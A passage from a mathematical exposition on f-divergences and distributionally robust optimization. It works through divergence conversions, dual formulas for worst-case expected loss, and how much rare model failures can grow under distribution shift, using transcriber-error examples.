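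When an outcome becomes far more common under Q than under P, its contribution to the divergence depends on how fast f(t)/t grows. Suppose Q gives an outcome probability 0.01 while its probability p under P shrinks. Each tenfold drop in p adds 0.023 nats to the KL contribution, because f(t)/t is log t, and multiplies the chi-squared contribution by about ten, because f(t)/t is close to t. For squared Hellinger and total variation, f(t)/t never exceeds ½, so the contribution never exceeds 0.005. This growth rate determines how common a rare failure can become inside a divergence ball and how much the ball limits losses in the tail.

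For outcomes that become rarer, the feature that matters is f(0). Reverse KL has an infinite f(0), so every finite ball keeps some probability on each outcome of P. Among the powers with positive α, f(0) is 1/α, and a higher order makes disappearance contribute less. (These values use the Cressie-Read form of each generator. Adding c(t − 1) lowers f(0) by c and raises the limit of f(t)/t by c, so only their sum, and whether each is finite, is independent of the form.)

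Love and Bayraksan classify divergences by whether f(0) and the limit of f(t)/t are finite. They say a divergence can "suppress" if it lets outcomes disappear and "pop" if it lets new outcomes appear. They suggest using a divergence that cannot suppress outcomes when those outcomes come from high-quality observations, and one that can when the data are poorly sampled or come from opinion. They recommend a divergence that can pop only if experts have named plausible outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

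Their numerical example also tests large matched radii. The problem is to choose the capacities of two electricity generators, given six scenarios for demand and availability, each observed once. The radius is 0.9225 for KL and reverse KL and exactly twice that, 1.845, for chi-squared, so the radii match.

| Set | Worst-case probability of the costliest scenario | Lowest worst-case probability of any scenario | Worst-case cost |
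|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.635 | 0 (three scenarios) | 30,735 |
| KL | 0.721 | 0.005 | 30,921 |
| Reverse KL | 0.775 | 0.025 | 30,714 |

The probabilities follow the pattern of the powers, with chi-squared penalizing increases in a scenario's probability most strongly and its removal least. KL can suppress scenarios in principle but kept all six at this radius, so that classification reveals little about its behavior under moderate shifts. The worst-case costs differ by less than 1%, but this is a mild test because each scenario starts with probability 1/6. No likelihood ratio can therefore exceed 6, and the generators differ most at much larger ratios.

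### Converting one divergence into another

An engineer may know the KL divergence of a shift and need its total variation, which limits the change in the probability of any event, including failure. Pinsker's inequality provides the conversion:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

The proof uses data processing to reduce the problem to two outcomes. Let A be the event that L exceeds 1, with probability a under P and b under Q. No event has a larger difference in probability between Q and P, so b − a is the total variation. Recording only whether A occurs cannot raise KL, so it is enough to bound the two-outcome KL from below. As a function of b, the two-outcome KL is zero with zero slope at b = a, and its second derivative is 1/(b(1 − b)), which is at least 4. The KL is therefore at least 2(b − a)², which is twice the squared total variation.

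Sason and Verdú remark that Pinsker's inequality does not appear in Pinsker's work. Combining two of his bounds gives a version with a far worse constant. Csiszár, Kullback and Kemperman proved the modern form.

For a KL of 2 or more, Pinsker's bound is at least 1 and conveys nothing, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality always stays below 1:

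total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation, √(1 − e^(−KL)), is tighter than Pinsker's bound, √(KL/2), when KL exceeds about 1.6 (*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, 2024). A simpler version, 1 − ½e^(−KL), is never tighter than √(1 − e^(−KL)). *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) raises its factor of ½ to e^(−1/e), about 0.69, by proving the case of two outcomes and then applying the data-processing inequality. The improved version is tighter than √(1 − e^(−KL)) when KL exceeds about 0.22.

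From chi-squared to KL the conversion is

KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared)

Q is P reweighted by L, so E_Q[L] = E_P[L²] = 1 + chi-squared. KL is the average of log L under Q, and the logarithm is concave, so KL is at most log E_Q[L] = log(1 + chi-squared).

For Gaussian shifts, all the quantities have simple formulas. Van Erven and Harremoës give the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians, which reduces to αμ²/2 when both have standard deviation 1 and the mean moves by μ. For μ = 1, order 1 gives KL = 0.5, and order 2 gives R₂ = 1, so chi-squared is e − 1 = 1.72. Order ½ gives a squared Hellinger distance of 1 − e^(−1/8) = 0.118. The two densities cross halfway between the means, so total variation is 2Φ(½) − 1 = 0.383, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

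| Shift | KL | Chi-squared | Squared Hellinger | Total variation | Pinsker bound | Bretagnolle-Huber bound | log(1 + chi-squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 | 0.0101 | 0.00125 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian, 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.118 | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, 2 standard deviations | 2 | 53.6 | 0.393 | 0.683 | 1.00 | 0.930 | 4.00 |
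| Speech, the new region | 0.165 | 0.616 | 0.033 | 0.180 | 0.287 | 0.390 | 0.480 |
| Speech, unfamiliar accents only | 3.91 | 49 | 0.859 | 0.980 | 1.40 | 0.990 | 3.91 |

Pinsker's bound is about 30% too high for a Gaussian shift of one standard deviation. It is closer for a fair coin that becomes 90% heads, where it gives 0.43 and the true total variation distance is 0.40. It is still a crude guide to failure rates, because for the new region it allows a rise of 29 percentage points whether the failure rate in the test was 30% or one in a million.

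The chi-squared conversion is exact in the last row because Q is P restricted to an event, so L takes a single value on the support of Q and the Rényi divergences of every order are equal. For the Gaussian shifts, the conversion gives twice the true KL. Sason and Verdú also prove that KL is at most half the sum of total variation and chi-squared. For the new region, this gives a bound of 0.398, compared with 0.480 from the chi-squared conversion.

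Total variation and squared Hellinger convert in both directions. Writing H² for squared Hellinger:

H² ≤ total variation ≤ √(H²(2 − H²))

For the one-standard-deviation shift, this places total variation between 0.118 and 0.470. Every f-divergence with a finite maximum is at most that maximum times the total variation, and Sason and Verdú show that no smaller constant works.

### The joint range, and why some conversions do not exist

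The joint range of two divergences is the set of all pairs of values they can take for the same two distributions, plotted as points in a plane. The boundary of this region gives the tightest possible bounds on one divergence in terms of the other. If the region extends upwards without limit at some horizontal value, then that value of the first divergence gives no upper bound on the second.

Harremoës and Vajda show that we can find this region by searching only pairs of distributions with two outcomes, instead of all pairs. Suppose we mix two pairs of distributions on separate sets of outcomes, using the same weights under P and Q, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Each divergence of the mixed pair is then the same weighted average of its two original values, so the joint range contains the line segment between any two of its points. They also prove that every point of the joint range lies on a segment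 between two points that come from two-outcome distributions. We can therefore find the whole region by calculating both divergences for all pairs of two-outcome distributions, plotting the results and filling in the segments between them. Four outcomes suffice for any point. *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013) extends the result to m divergences at once, for which m + 2 outcomes suffice.

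At a KL of 0.5, this calculation gives a maximum total variation of about 0.486, so Pinsker's bound of 0.5 is nearly the best possible. At the same KL, total variation can also be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if an outcome's probability rises from about 10⁻²²⁰ to 0.001, KL is about 0.5 but total variation is only 0.001. Lowering the starting probability further raises KL without limit while total variation stays at about 0.001, so total variation gives no upper limit on KL.

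KL gives no upper limit on chi-squared either. When an outcome's probability rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 0.001, KL is about 0.04 nats and chi-squared is about 10¹⁴. The gap is so large because the chi-squared generator exceeds the KL generator by a factor that grows without limit as the probability ratio t increases, and t can be arbitrarily large if the outcome is rare enough under P.

Neither KL nor reverse KL bounds the other. Harremoës and Vajda show that the two divergences can take any pair of positive values. Suppose one of two outcomes has probability 0.001 under P and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under Q. Then KL(Q‖P) is 0.001 nats and KL(P‖Q) is 2.3 nats. Replacing 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ raises KL(P‖Q) to 23 nats and leaves KL(Q‖P) almost unchanged.

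These results determine when a guarantee for one ball also covers another. A chi-squared ball of radius x lies inside the KL ball of radius log(1 + x), so any bound that holds throughout the KL ball also holds throughout the chi-squared ball. But if P has arbitrarily rare outcomes, no chi-squared ball of finite radius contains a KL ball of any positive radius, so a chi-squared guarantee covers only part of the KL ball.

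The missing conversions exist when there are finitely many outcomes, but they depend on the probability of the rarest one. Sason and Verdú quote a result of Csiszár and Talata that bounds KL by four times the squared total variation, divided by the smallest probability in P. For the new region this gives 4 × 0.18² / 0.02 = 6.5 nats. The true value is 0.165 nats, and no distribution on the three kinds of recording can be more than 3.9 nats from P, so the bound is uninformative. If every recording counts as a separate outcome, the smallest probability is far lower and the bound is even looser.

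A ratio cap avoids this difficulty because it limits t directly. If L never exceeds c, then KL is at most log c, chi-squared at most c − 1 and total variation at most 1 − 1/c, however rare the outcomes are. For c = 6, these bounds are 1.79, 5 and 0.83. The cap does not bound reverse KL, because an outcome's probability can still fall to zero.

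## From a radius to a bound on expected loss

Finding the worst case over a divergence ball requires a weight L for every outcome, so a test set of a million recordings gives a million unknowns. Convex duality reduces these to two, however large the test set is. For several common divergences, the problem reduces further, to one unknown or none.

The same example applies to every divergence below. A transcriber has a loss of 0 on 90% of test recordings, 1 on 9% (a harmless slip) and 10 on 1% (a mistake that reverses the meaning). The expected loss is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.19. The average squared loss is 1.09, so the variance is V = 1.09 − 0.19² ≈ 1.054.

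### Two multipliers replace the weights

The problem is to maximise E_P[L · ℓ] over weights L ≥ 0, subject to E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[f(L)] ≤ ρ. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the radius and a multiplier η, of either sign, to the total probability, and add both constraints to the objective:

E_P[L · ℓ] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(L)]) + η(1 − E_P[L])

For any L in the ball, the second term is at least zero and the third is exactly zero, so the whole expression is at least the expected loss. Its maximum over all L ≥ 0, including weights that break the constraints, is therefore an upper bound on the worst case. Collecting the terms in L gives

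η + λρ + E_P[L(ℓ − η) − λ f(L)]

No constraint now ties one outcome to another, so each weight can be chosen separately. A weight of t on an outcome with loss ℓ contributes t(ℓ − η) − λ f(t), which is λ times [ts − f(t)] with s = (ℓ − η)/λ. The largest value of ts − f(t) over t ≥ 0 is the convex conjugate of f, written f*(s). The bound becomes

worst-case expected loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of: η + λρ + λ · E_P[f*((ℓ − η)/λ)]

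So far the argument proves only "at most". Duchi and Namkoong take the equality from earlier work by Shapiro and by Ben-Tal and co-authors.

In this formula, η is a reference level of loss, and outcomes gain or lose weight according to how far their loss lies above or below it. λ is the penalty, in units of loss, for each unit of divergence, so λρ is the penalty for the whole radius. The last term is an average over the test data. Each outcome contributes the largest value, over its possible weights, of its weighted loss minus η times the weight and λ times the divergence that the weight adds.

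Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in a survey also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain why the two sides are equal. They treat the worst-case expected loss as a function of the radius and the total probability. This function is concave, because averaging two sets of weights averages their expected losses and, since f is convex, gives a divergence no higher than the average of their divergences. Each choice of λ and η defines a plane that lies on or above the function, and in the interior of its domain a concave function equals the lowest of such planes. The problem is in the interior when the radius is positive, because P itself has divergence 0, which is strictly below the radius.

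Any λ and η give a valid bound, so stopping the search early can only make the bound too high. The best weight for an outcome depends only on its loss, so the engineer needs only the distribution of losses from the recordings. The previous section showed that scoring cannot raise a divergence. Scoring leaves the divergence of the worst-case distribution unchanged, so a ball around the recordings and a ball of the same radius around the losses give the same worst case.

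The generator determines how the weights vary with the loss. Wherever f is smooth and the weight is positive, f′(L) = (ℓ − η)/λ.

| Divergence | Conjugate f*(s) | Worst-case weight L |
|---|---|---|
| KL | e^(s − 1) | exponential in the loss |
| Chi-squared | s + s²/4 if s ≥ −2, otherwise −1 | a straight line in the loss, cut off at zero |
| Total variation | s if s is between −½ and ½, −½ below that, infinite above | reduced on the lowest losses, raised on the highest, 1 between them |
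| Ratio cap c | c · max(s, 0) | c above the level η, zero below it |
| Cressie-Read power of order α > 1 | [((α − 1)s + 1)₊^(α/(α − 1)) − 1]/α | a power 1/(α − 1) of the excess over a threshold |

(The subscript + replaces a negative number with zero.)

### KL and exponential tilting

For the generator t log t, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives the conjugate e^(s − 1). Put it into the dual and set the derivative with respect to η to zero. The result is that the weights must average 1, which fixes η and leaves one unknown:

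worst-case expected loss = minimum over λ > 0 of: λρ + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)]

With a radius of 0.1 nats, the example gives these bounds:

| λ | λρ + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 0.915 |
| 4.61 | 0.898 |
| 5 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 1.26 |

The worst case is 0.898, nearly five times the test average. The function of λ is convex, so the search is easy. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) uses Newton's method on the same kind of dual to find the lowest average reward a decision rule could earn in a KL ball around past data.

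The formula also has a shorter proof. The Donsker-Varadhan formula states that for any function g with a finite exponential average,

log E_P[e^g] = maximum over Q of: E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P)

Setting g = ℓ/λ and multiplying by λ gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λ · KL(Q‖P) + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] for every Q, and inside the ball KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses this route with the signs reversed, because in reinforcement learning the worst case is the lowest reward. (If the loss has no upper limit, the exponential average can be infinite for every λ, and then so is the worst case.)

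The distribution that attains the maximum is the exponential tilt of P, with weights

L = e^(ℓ/λ) / E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)]

At λ = 4.61, a loss of 1 gets 1.24 times the weight of a loss of 0, and a loss of 10 gets 8.75 times. Multiplying the original probabilities by these weights and dividing by the average weight gives probabilities of 0.819, 0.102 and 0.080 for losses of 0, 1 and 10. The probability of a loss of 10 rises about eightfold, from 1% to 8%, while that of a loss of 1 rises only from 9% to 10%.

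An identity in *GAV* (2026), a paper on an experimentation environment for agents that work on partial differential equations, leads to a direct proof that no other distribution in the ball does worse. Let T be the tilt whose divergence from P is exactly ρ. For every Q with a finite KL divergence from P,

E_Q[ℓ] = E_T[ℓ] − λ[ρ − KL(Q‖P)] − λ · KL(Q‖T)

The expected loss under Q is lower than the worst case by λ times the difference between the radius and Q's divergence from the center of the ball, plus λ times Q's divergence from T. If Q is in the ball, neither term is negative, and both are zero only when Q is T.

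The tilted distribution T can move only a limited distance from P. As λ falls towards zero, T approaches the distribution in which every loss is 10, which lies log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from P. At that radius and beyond, the worst-case expected loss is 10.

### Chi-squared and the other powers

For chi-squared the worst case needs no search at all. Since L − 1 averages zero under P, the rise in expected loss equals E_P[(L − 1)(ℓ − mean)]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most the square root of E_P[(L − 1)²] · V, and the first factor is the chi-squared divergence. Hence

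worst-case expected loss = mean + √(ρV)

In the example with a radius of 0.2, this is 0.19 + √(0.2 × 1.054) = 0.649. Equality requires L − 1 to be proportional to ℓ − mean:

L = 1 + √(ρ/V) · (ℓ − mean)

The weights are 0.917, 1.353 and 5.274, and the probabilities 0.826, 0.122 and 0.053.

The formula for L is a straight line, so at a large enough radius it turns negative for the lowest losses. The result is exact as long as this does not happen, that is, while

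ρ ≤ V / (mean − lowest loss)²

Here the limit is a radius of 1.054/0.19² = 29.2, where the worst-case expected loss is 5.74. At larger radii, the worst-case distribution still gives a zero loss probability zero, and mean + √(ρV) is still an upper bound but exceeds the worst case. At a radius of 99, where the ball first contains the distribution made up only of losses of 10, the formula gives 10.4, more than the largest possible loss. The limit is much lower for a system that fails most of the time, because its mean loss is far above the lowest loss.

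Duchi and Namkoong obtain a formula for every Cressie-Read power with α > 1 by minimising over λ algebraically. Writing α* for α/(α − 1), the worst case is

minimum over η of: η + (1 + α(α − 1)ρ)^(1/α) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^α*])^(1/α*)

Only losses above the threshold η contribute, and the worst-case distribution gives zero weight to outcomes below it. The exponent α* determines how strongly the largest losses dominate. It is 2 for chi-squared and grows without limit as α falls towards 1, where the power divergence becomes KL.

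All the Cressie-Read powers share the same matched radius ρ. With ρ = 0.1, which equals 0.2 for chi-squared without the factor of one half:

| Order α | α* | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | infinite | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 2 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.46 |

In the chi-squared row, the best threshold is −2.11, which is below every loss in the example, so every outcome keeps positive probability and the formula agrees with mean + √(ρV). The spread from 0.46 to 0.90 is large for radii that are supposed to match. The KL worst-case distribution, for instance, has a chi-squared divergence of 0.49 from P, far outside the chi-squared ball of radius 0.2.

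### Total variation and the ratio cap

For total variation, the worst case moves probability ρ from the lowest loss to the highest, as it did in the speech example:

worst-case expected loss = mean + ρ · (highest loss − lowest loss)

With a radius of 0.1, the probability of a zero loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the probability of a loss of 10 rises from 0.01 to 0.11, and the expected loss becomes 0.19 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.19. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) states this result for radii smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome, but the argument holds until the lowest loss has no probability left, which happens here at a radius of 0.90. Beyond that, the probability of the next lowest loss starts to fall. At a radius of 0.95, the probability of a zero loss is 0, the probability of a slip has fallen from 0.09 to 0.04, and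 the expected loss is 9.64.

The ratio cap instead limits each weight to c. Its conjugate is c · max(s, 0), so λ cancels out of every term except λρ and is best set to zero. This leaves

worst-case expected loss = minimum over η of: η + c · E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]

This is the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss on the worst 1/c of the data. Gotoh and colleagues describe a greedy method for finding the weights, which multiplies the probability of the highest loss by c, then does the same for the next highest, and stops when the total reaches 1. With c = 5, the probability of a loss of 10 rises to 0.05 and that of a loss of 1 to 0.45. The remaining 0.50 stays on zero loss, so the expected loss is 0.95. With c = 20, the probability of a loss of 10 rises to 0.20, a loss of 1 takes the remaining 0.80, and the expected loss is 2.8.

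| Set | Probability of loss 0 | Probability of loss 1 | Probability of loss 10 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test distribution P | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 0.826 | 0.122 | 0.053 | 0.65 |
| KL, 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.90 |
| Ratio cap, 5 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 1.19 |

Only the chi-squared and KL radii match, so the last column can't be used to rank the four divergences by strictness. The shapes of the distributions are more informative. KL and the ratio cap give almost the same expected loss, but KL does so mainly by making the rare serious mistake more common, while the ratio cap makes both kinds of error five times as common.

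A second transcriber has a loss of 1 on 19% of recordings and 0 on the rest. Its average loss is also 0.19, but it never reverses the meaning. The ratio cap of 5 gives both transcribers a worst case of 0.95, whereas the KL radius of 0.1 gives 0.90 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

Duchi and Namkoong interpret the ratio cap in terms of groups. A distribution Q satisfies L ≤ c exactly when the test data could be a mixture in which Q has a share of at least 1/c, so a cap of 5 covers every group that forms at least a fifth of the test population. They also note that the worst case for any f-divergence is a worst case over mixtures of conditional values-at-risk. In the KL row above, the mixture gives a weight of 91.0% to the average loss over all the data (0.19), 2.2% to the average over the worst tenth (1.9) and 6.8% to the average over the worst hundredth (10), which adds up to 0.90. A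 KL ball therefore doesn't correspond to a single group size, and Duchi and Namkoong call the precise connection between the two challenging.

### Small radii and the variance

As the previous section showed, a small ball of any smooth divergence is almost a chi-squared ball, here of radius 2ρ/f″(1). The chi-squared formula then gives an approximation for the whole smooth part of the family, which Gotoh and colleagues derive:

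worst-case expected loss ≈ mean + √(2ρV / f″(1))

The choice of divergence affects only the constant f″(1), which cancels when the radii are matched. The remaining factor is the variance of the loss, which depends on the model and its test data. If two models have the same average loss, the one whose losses vary more is more sensitive to small shifts.

The worst case rises with the square root of the radius, so even a small radius adds a noticeable amount, and dividing the radius by four only halves that amount. For total variation, the increase is instead ρ times the range of the loss. For a ratio cap c slightly above 1, the increase is (c − 1) · (mean − lowest loss), which, as Gotoh and colleagues note, reflects only how far losses extend below the mean. The two transcribers had the same worst case under the cap because they have the same mean and the same lowest loss, and the formula still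 holds for both at c = 5.

For KL, *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) derives the expansion from the dual. To second order, log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] is mean/λ + V/(2λ²), so the dual objective is approximately λρ + mean + V/(2λ). This is minimized at λ = √(V/(2ρ)), where it equals mean + √(2ρV). The table compares this approximation with the exact KL worst case.

| KL radius ρ | mean + √(2ρV) | Exact KL worst case |
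|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.363 |
| 0.1 | 0.649 | 0.898 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 3.64 |

The middle column is also the exact chi-squared worst case at the matched radius 2ρ. The approximation is accurate to about 1% at 0.001 nats but gives less than half the true value at 1 nat, because the loss has a long upper tail. As the tilt makes the loss of 10 more common, the variance rises from 1.05 under P to 7.2 at a radius of 0.1, but the expansion uses only the variance under P.

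If the loss is Gaussian, tilting changes its mean but not its variance, so the approximation is exact at every radius. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for a loss that is a linear function of Gaussian data and credit the result to Hu and Hong. The worst-case distribution is the original Gaussian shifted up by √(2ρ) standard deviations, which is 0.45 at a radius of 0.1 nats.

For a skewed loss like the one in the example, mean + √(2ρV) is an estimate, not a bound. Putting the approximate λ into the exact dual does give a bound. At ρ = 0.1, the approximate λ is 2.30, half the optimal value. The dual then gives 1.60, a loose upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in the ball.

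The variance also explains why converting a KL radius to total variation first gives a much looser bound. By Pinsker's inequality, 0.1 nats allows a total variation of at most √0.05 = 0.224, so the total variation formula gives 0.19 + 0.224 × 10 = 2.43, nearly three times the true KL worst case. The KL dual gives the same number if the variance is replaced by its largest possible value. The second derivative of log E_P[e^(βℓ)] with respect to β is the variance of the loss under the tilted distribution, a fact that *GAV* also uses, and a loss between 0 and 10 has a variance of at most 25. Substituting 25 for V gives 0.19 + √(2 × 0.1 × 25) = 2.43. The conversion therefore discards all the information in the test data about the loss except its mean and range.

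### A hard radius or a penalty

Instead of excluding every distribution beyond a radius, an analysis can allow all of them and subtract a penalty that grows with the divergence:

maximum over Q of: E_Q[ℓ] − θ · D_f(Q‖P)

*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) traces the KL version to the "multiplier preferences" of Hansen and Sargent. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, its penalised value is θ log E_P[e^(ℓ/θ)], which is the KL dual without the term λρ. The worst case over a ball can therefore be found by adding θρ to the penalised value and minimising the sum over θ. The paper states that minimising the worst case over a ball is equivalent to minimising the penalised value for one specific θ.

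In the example that θ is 4.61, and the penalised value is 0.436. This is not the expected loss under any worst case. It is the starting point of a guarantee that covers every Q at once:

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ 0.436 + 4.61 · KL(Q‖P)

On a graph of the worst case against the radius, the right-hand side is a straight line that touches the curve at 0.1 nats, where both equal 0.90, and lies above it everywhere else. At 0.01 nats the line gives 0.48 and the curve 0.36, and at 1 nat they give 5.05 and 3.64. The penalised guarantee is therefore looser at every other radius, but it still holds if the shift is larger than expected. An engineer with a hard radius can get the same protection by calculating the whole curve, but this requires a separate search for each radius.

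The θ that matches a given radius depends on the loss, so a fixed penalty is hard to interpret across models. A hard radius applies the same set of shifts to every model, whereas a penalty applies the same exchange rate between loss and divergence, and the size of the shift it selects varies. A θ of 4.61 selects a distribution 0.1 nats from P for the first transcriber but only 0.004 nats from P for the second, whose loss never exceeds 1. The shift also changes with the units of the loss: if the first transcriber's losses were recorded as 0, 2 and 20, the same θ would select a distribution 1.28 nats away, while the worst case at a hard radius of 0.1 would only double, to 1.80.

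## How much a rare failure can grow inside each set

When the loss records only failure or success, the worst-case expected loss is the highest failure rate of any distribution in the ball. For a given divergence, this rate depends only on the ball's radius and the failure rate in the test, so it can be found without searching over weights or multipliers.

### Two outcomes are enough

Let p be the failure rate under P and q the failure rate under Q. Sort all outcomes into failures and successes. The likelihood ratio is q/p for the group of failures and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for the group of successes. By the data processing inequality, sorting cannot raise a divergence, so every Q in the ball satisfies

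p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

Some Q reaches this limit. Multiplying the probability of every failure by q/p and that of every success by (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives a Q whose divergence from P equals the left-hand side. The left-hand side is zero at q = p and grows as q rises, so the worst-case failure rate is the q at which it equals ρ, or 100% if it stays below ρ for every q.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use the same reduction to find worst-case quantiles of a model's scores.

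For chi-squared the equation has the solution

q = p + √(ρp(1 − p))

This is the formula mean + √(ρV) again, because a loss of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p). (Cauchois and colleagues write 2ρ instead of ρ, which fits a generator of ½(t − 1)².) For squared Hellinger, the equation becomes √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − ρ. For KL, q must be found numerically. With p = 1% and a radius of 0.1 nats, the solution is q = 8.05%, since 0.0805 × log 8.05 + 0.9195 × log(0.9195/0.99) = 0.168 − 0.068 = 0.100.

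### One per cent and one in a million

The table uses matched radii for chi-squared, KL and squared Hellinger. Total variation and the ratio cap have no matched radius, so the table uses 0.1 for total variation and 10 for the ratio cap, which puts both close to the others at p = 1%.

| Set | Worst case from p = 1% | Worst case from p = one in a million | Growth in the second case | Approximate rate for small p |
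|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap, 10 | 10% | 0.001% | 10 times | cp |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 5.45% | 0.045% | 448 times | √(ρp) |
| KL, 0.1 | 8.05% | 1.19% | 11,900 times | q solves q(log(q/p) − 1) = ρ |
| Squared Hellinger, 0.025 | 10.15% | 4.98% | 49,800 times | 2ρ − ρ² |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 11% | 10.0001% | 100,001 times | ρ |

The five sets differ by a factor of two in how much a 1% failure probability can grow, and by a factor of ten thousand when the probability is one in a million. An engineer who compares divergences on common failures will therefore learn almost nothing about how they compare on rare ones.

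The differences come from how fast f grows. Suppose p is tiny and the failure rate rises to a per cent or so. The successes lose only a per cent of their probability, so their likelihood ratio stays near 1. With f in the form that has zero slope at 1, the successes add very little, and the failures account for nearly the whole radius:

p · f(q/p) ≈ ρ, so q ≈ p · f⁻¹(ρ/p)

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) proves that this approximation becomes exact as p falls to zero, provided f(t)/t grows without limit. For chi-squared, f⁻¹ is essentially a square root, so q shrinks like √p, and a failure that is a hundred times rarer in the test is only ten times rarer in the worst case.

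For KL, the form of the generator with zero slope at t = 1 is t log t − t + 1, which gives q(log(q/p) − 1) ≈ ρ. The measured rate p now enters only through its logarithm, so dividing it by ten, from one in a million to one in ten million, lowers the worst-case rate q by only about a fifth. The approximation is good for rare failures and slightly too high for common ones. At p = 1%, it gives 8.6%, while the exact answer is 8.05%.

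When f(t)/t has a finite limit, Birghila and colleagues show that q approaches a positive constant instead as p approaches zero. For squared Hellinger at 0.025, the constant is 4.94%, so even a failure with probability zero in the test would happen in about one in twenty cases under some distribution in this ball. The ratio cap is at the opposite extreme because q/p never exceeds c, however small p is.

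Higher Cressie-Read powers lie between chi-squared and the cap, with q proportional to p^(1 − 1/α). At order 4 and the matched radius of 0.1, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to 0.0033%. Hölder's inequality gives a short bound in terms of the Rényi divergence R_α of the same order:

log q ≤ (1 − 1/α) · (log p + R_α)

At order 4 this gives 0.0039%, not far above the exact value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) builds its bounds this way, from one term for the reference model and another for the Rényi divergence of the true model. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends sets based on Rényi divergences for the same purpose.

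### Working backwards from a target

An engineer with a target for q can put it straight into the left-hand side of the two-outcome equation. The result is the radius at which the worst case reaches the target. For a target of 1%:

| Set | Radius from p = 0.1% | Radius from p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chi-squared | 0.081 | 100 |
| KL | 0.0141 | 0.0822 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.00235 | 0.00491 |
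| Total variation | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |

Making the failure a thousand times rarer multiplies the tolerable chi-squared radius by more than a thousand, but the KL radius by less than six. It makes little difference for squared Hellinger and total variation, because radii above 0.00501 and 0.01 respectively cannot meet the target, however low the measured failure rate is.

The equation also works the other way, with the radius fixed and p unknown. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, Jiang and Guan showed that a limit on the worst-case failure rate over an f-divergence ball is equivalent to a stricter limit on the rate under P, and a bisection search finds the stricter limit. For KL it is approximately

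p ≈ q · e^(−1 − ρ/q)

Because of the exponent, keeping the failure rate below 1% throughout a KL ball of radius 0.1 nats requires a measured rate below about one in six million. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 18 million test inputs with no failures. For the same target, a chi-squared ball of radius 0.2 requires a measured rate below 0.046%, which takes about 6,600 inputs, and a cap of 10 on the density ratio requires 0.1%, which takes about 3,000. For a target of 0.1%, the chi-squared ball needs about 600,000 inputs, while the KL ball requires a measured rate of about 10⁻⁴⁷, which is too low for any test to confirm.

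The KL worst case reaches 100% at the radius of log(1/p) derived earlier, which is 13.8 nats for a failure rate of one in a million. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) finds the same threshold in reinforcement learning, where a system learns which action to take in each state. Here p is the probability of the rarest transition between states. If the radius is at least log(1/p), the system has to plan as though the worst possible transition will happen at every step. The number of samples it needs then grows in proportion to 1/p, because it can detect the rarest transition only by sampling it.

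### A vanishing divergence with a large gap in the tail

So far the radius has stayed fixed while the failure became rarer. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that no positive radius is small enough to limit a failure's relative growth regardless of how rare the failure is.

Developers may test a model on thousands or millions of inputs and then deploy it on far more. Each input has a risk score, which measures how close the model comes to failing on it, and the developers want to forecast the score that one deployment input in N exceeds. The shift between test and deployment scores can be measured by the KL divergence or by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Even when both measures are small, the one-in-N scores can be far apart. For any positive limit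 on both measures, any gap D, and every sufficiently large N, there are test and deployment distributions that satisfy the limit but have one-in-N scores at least D apart.

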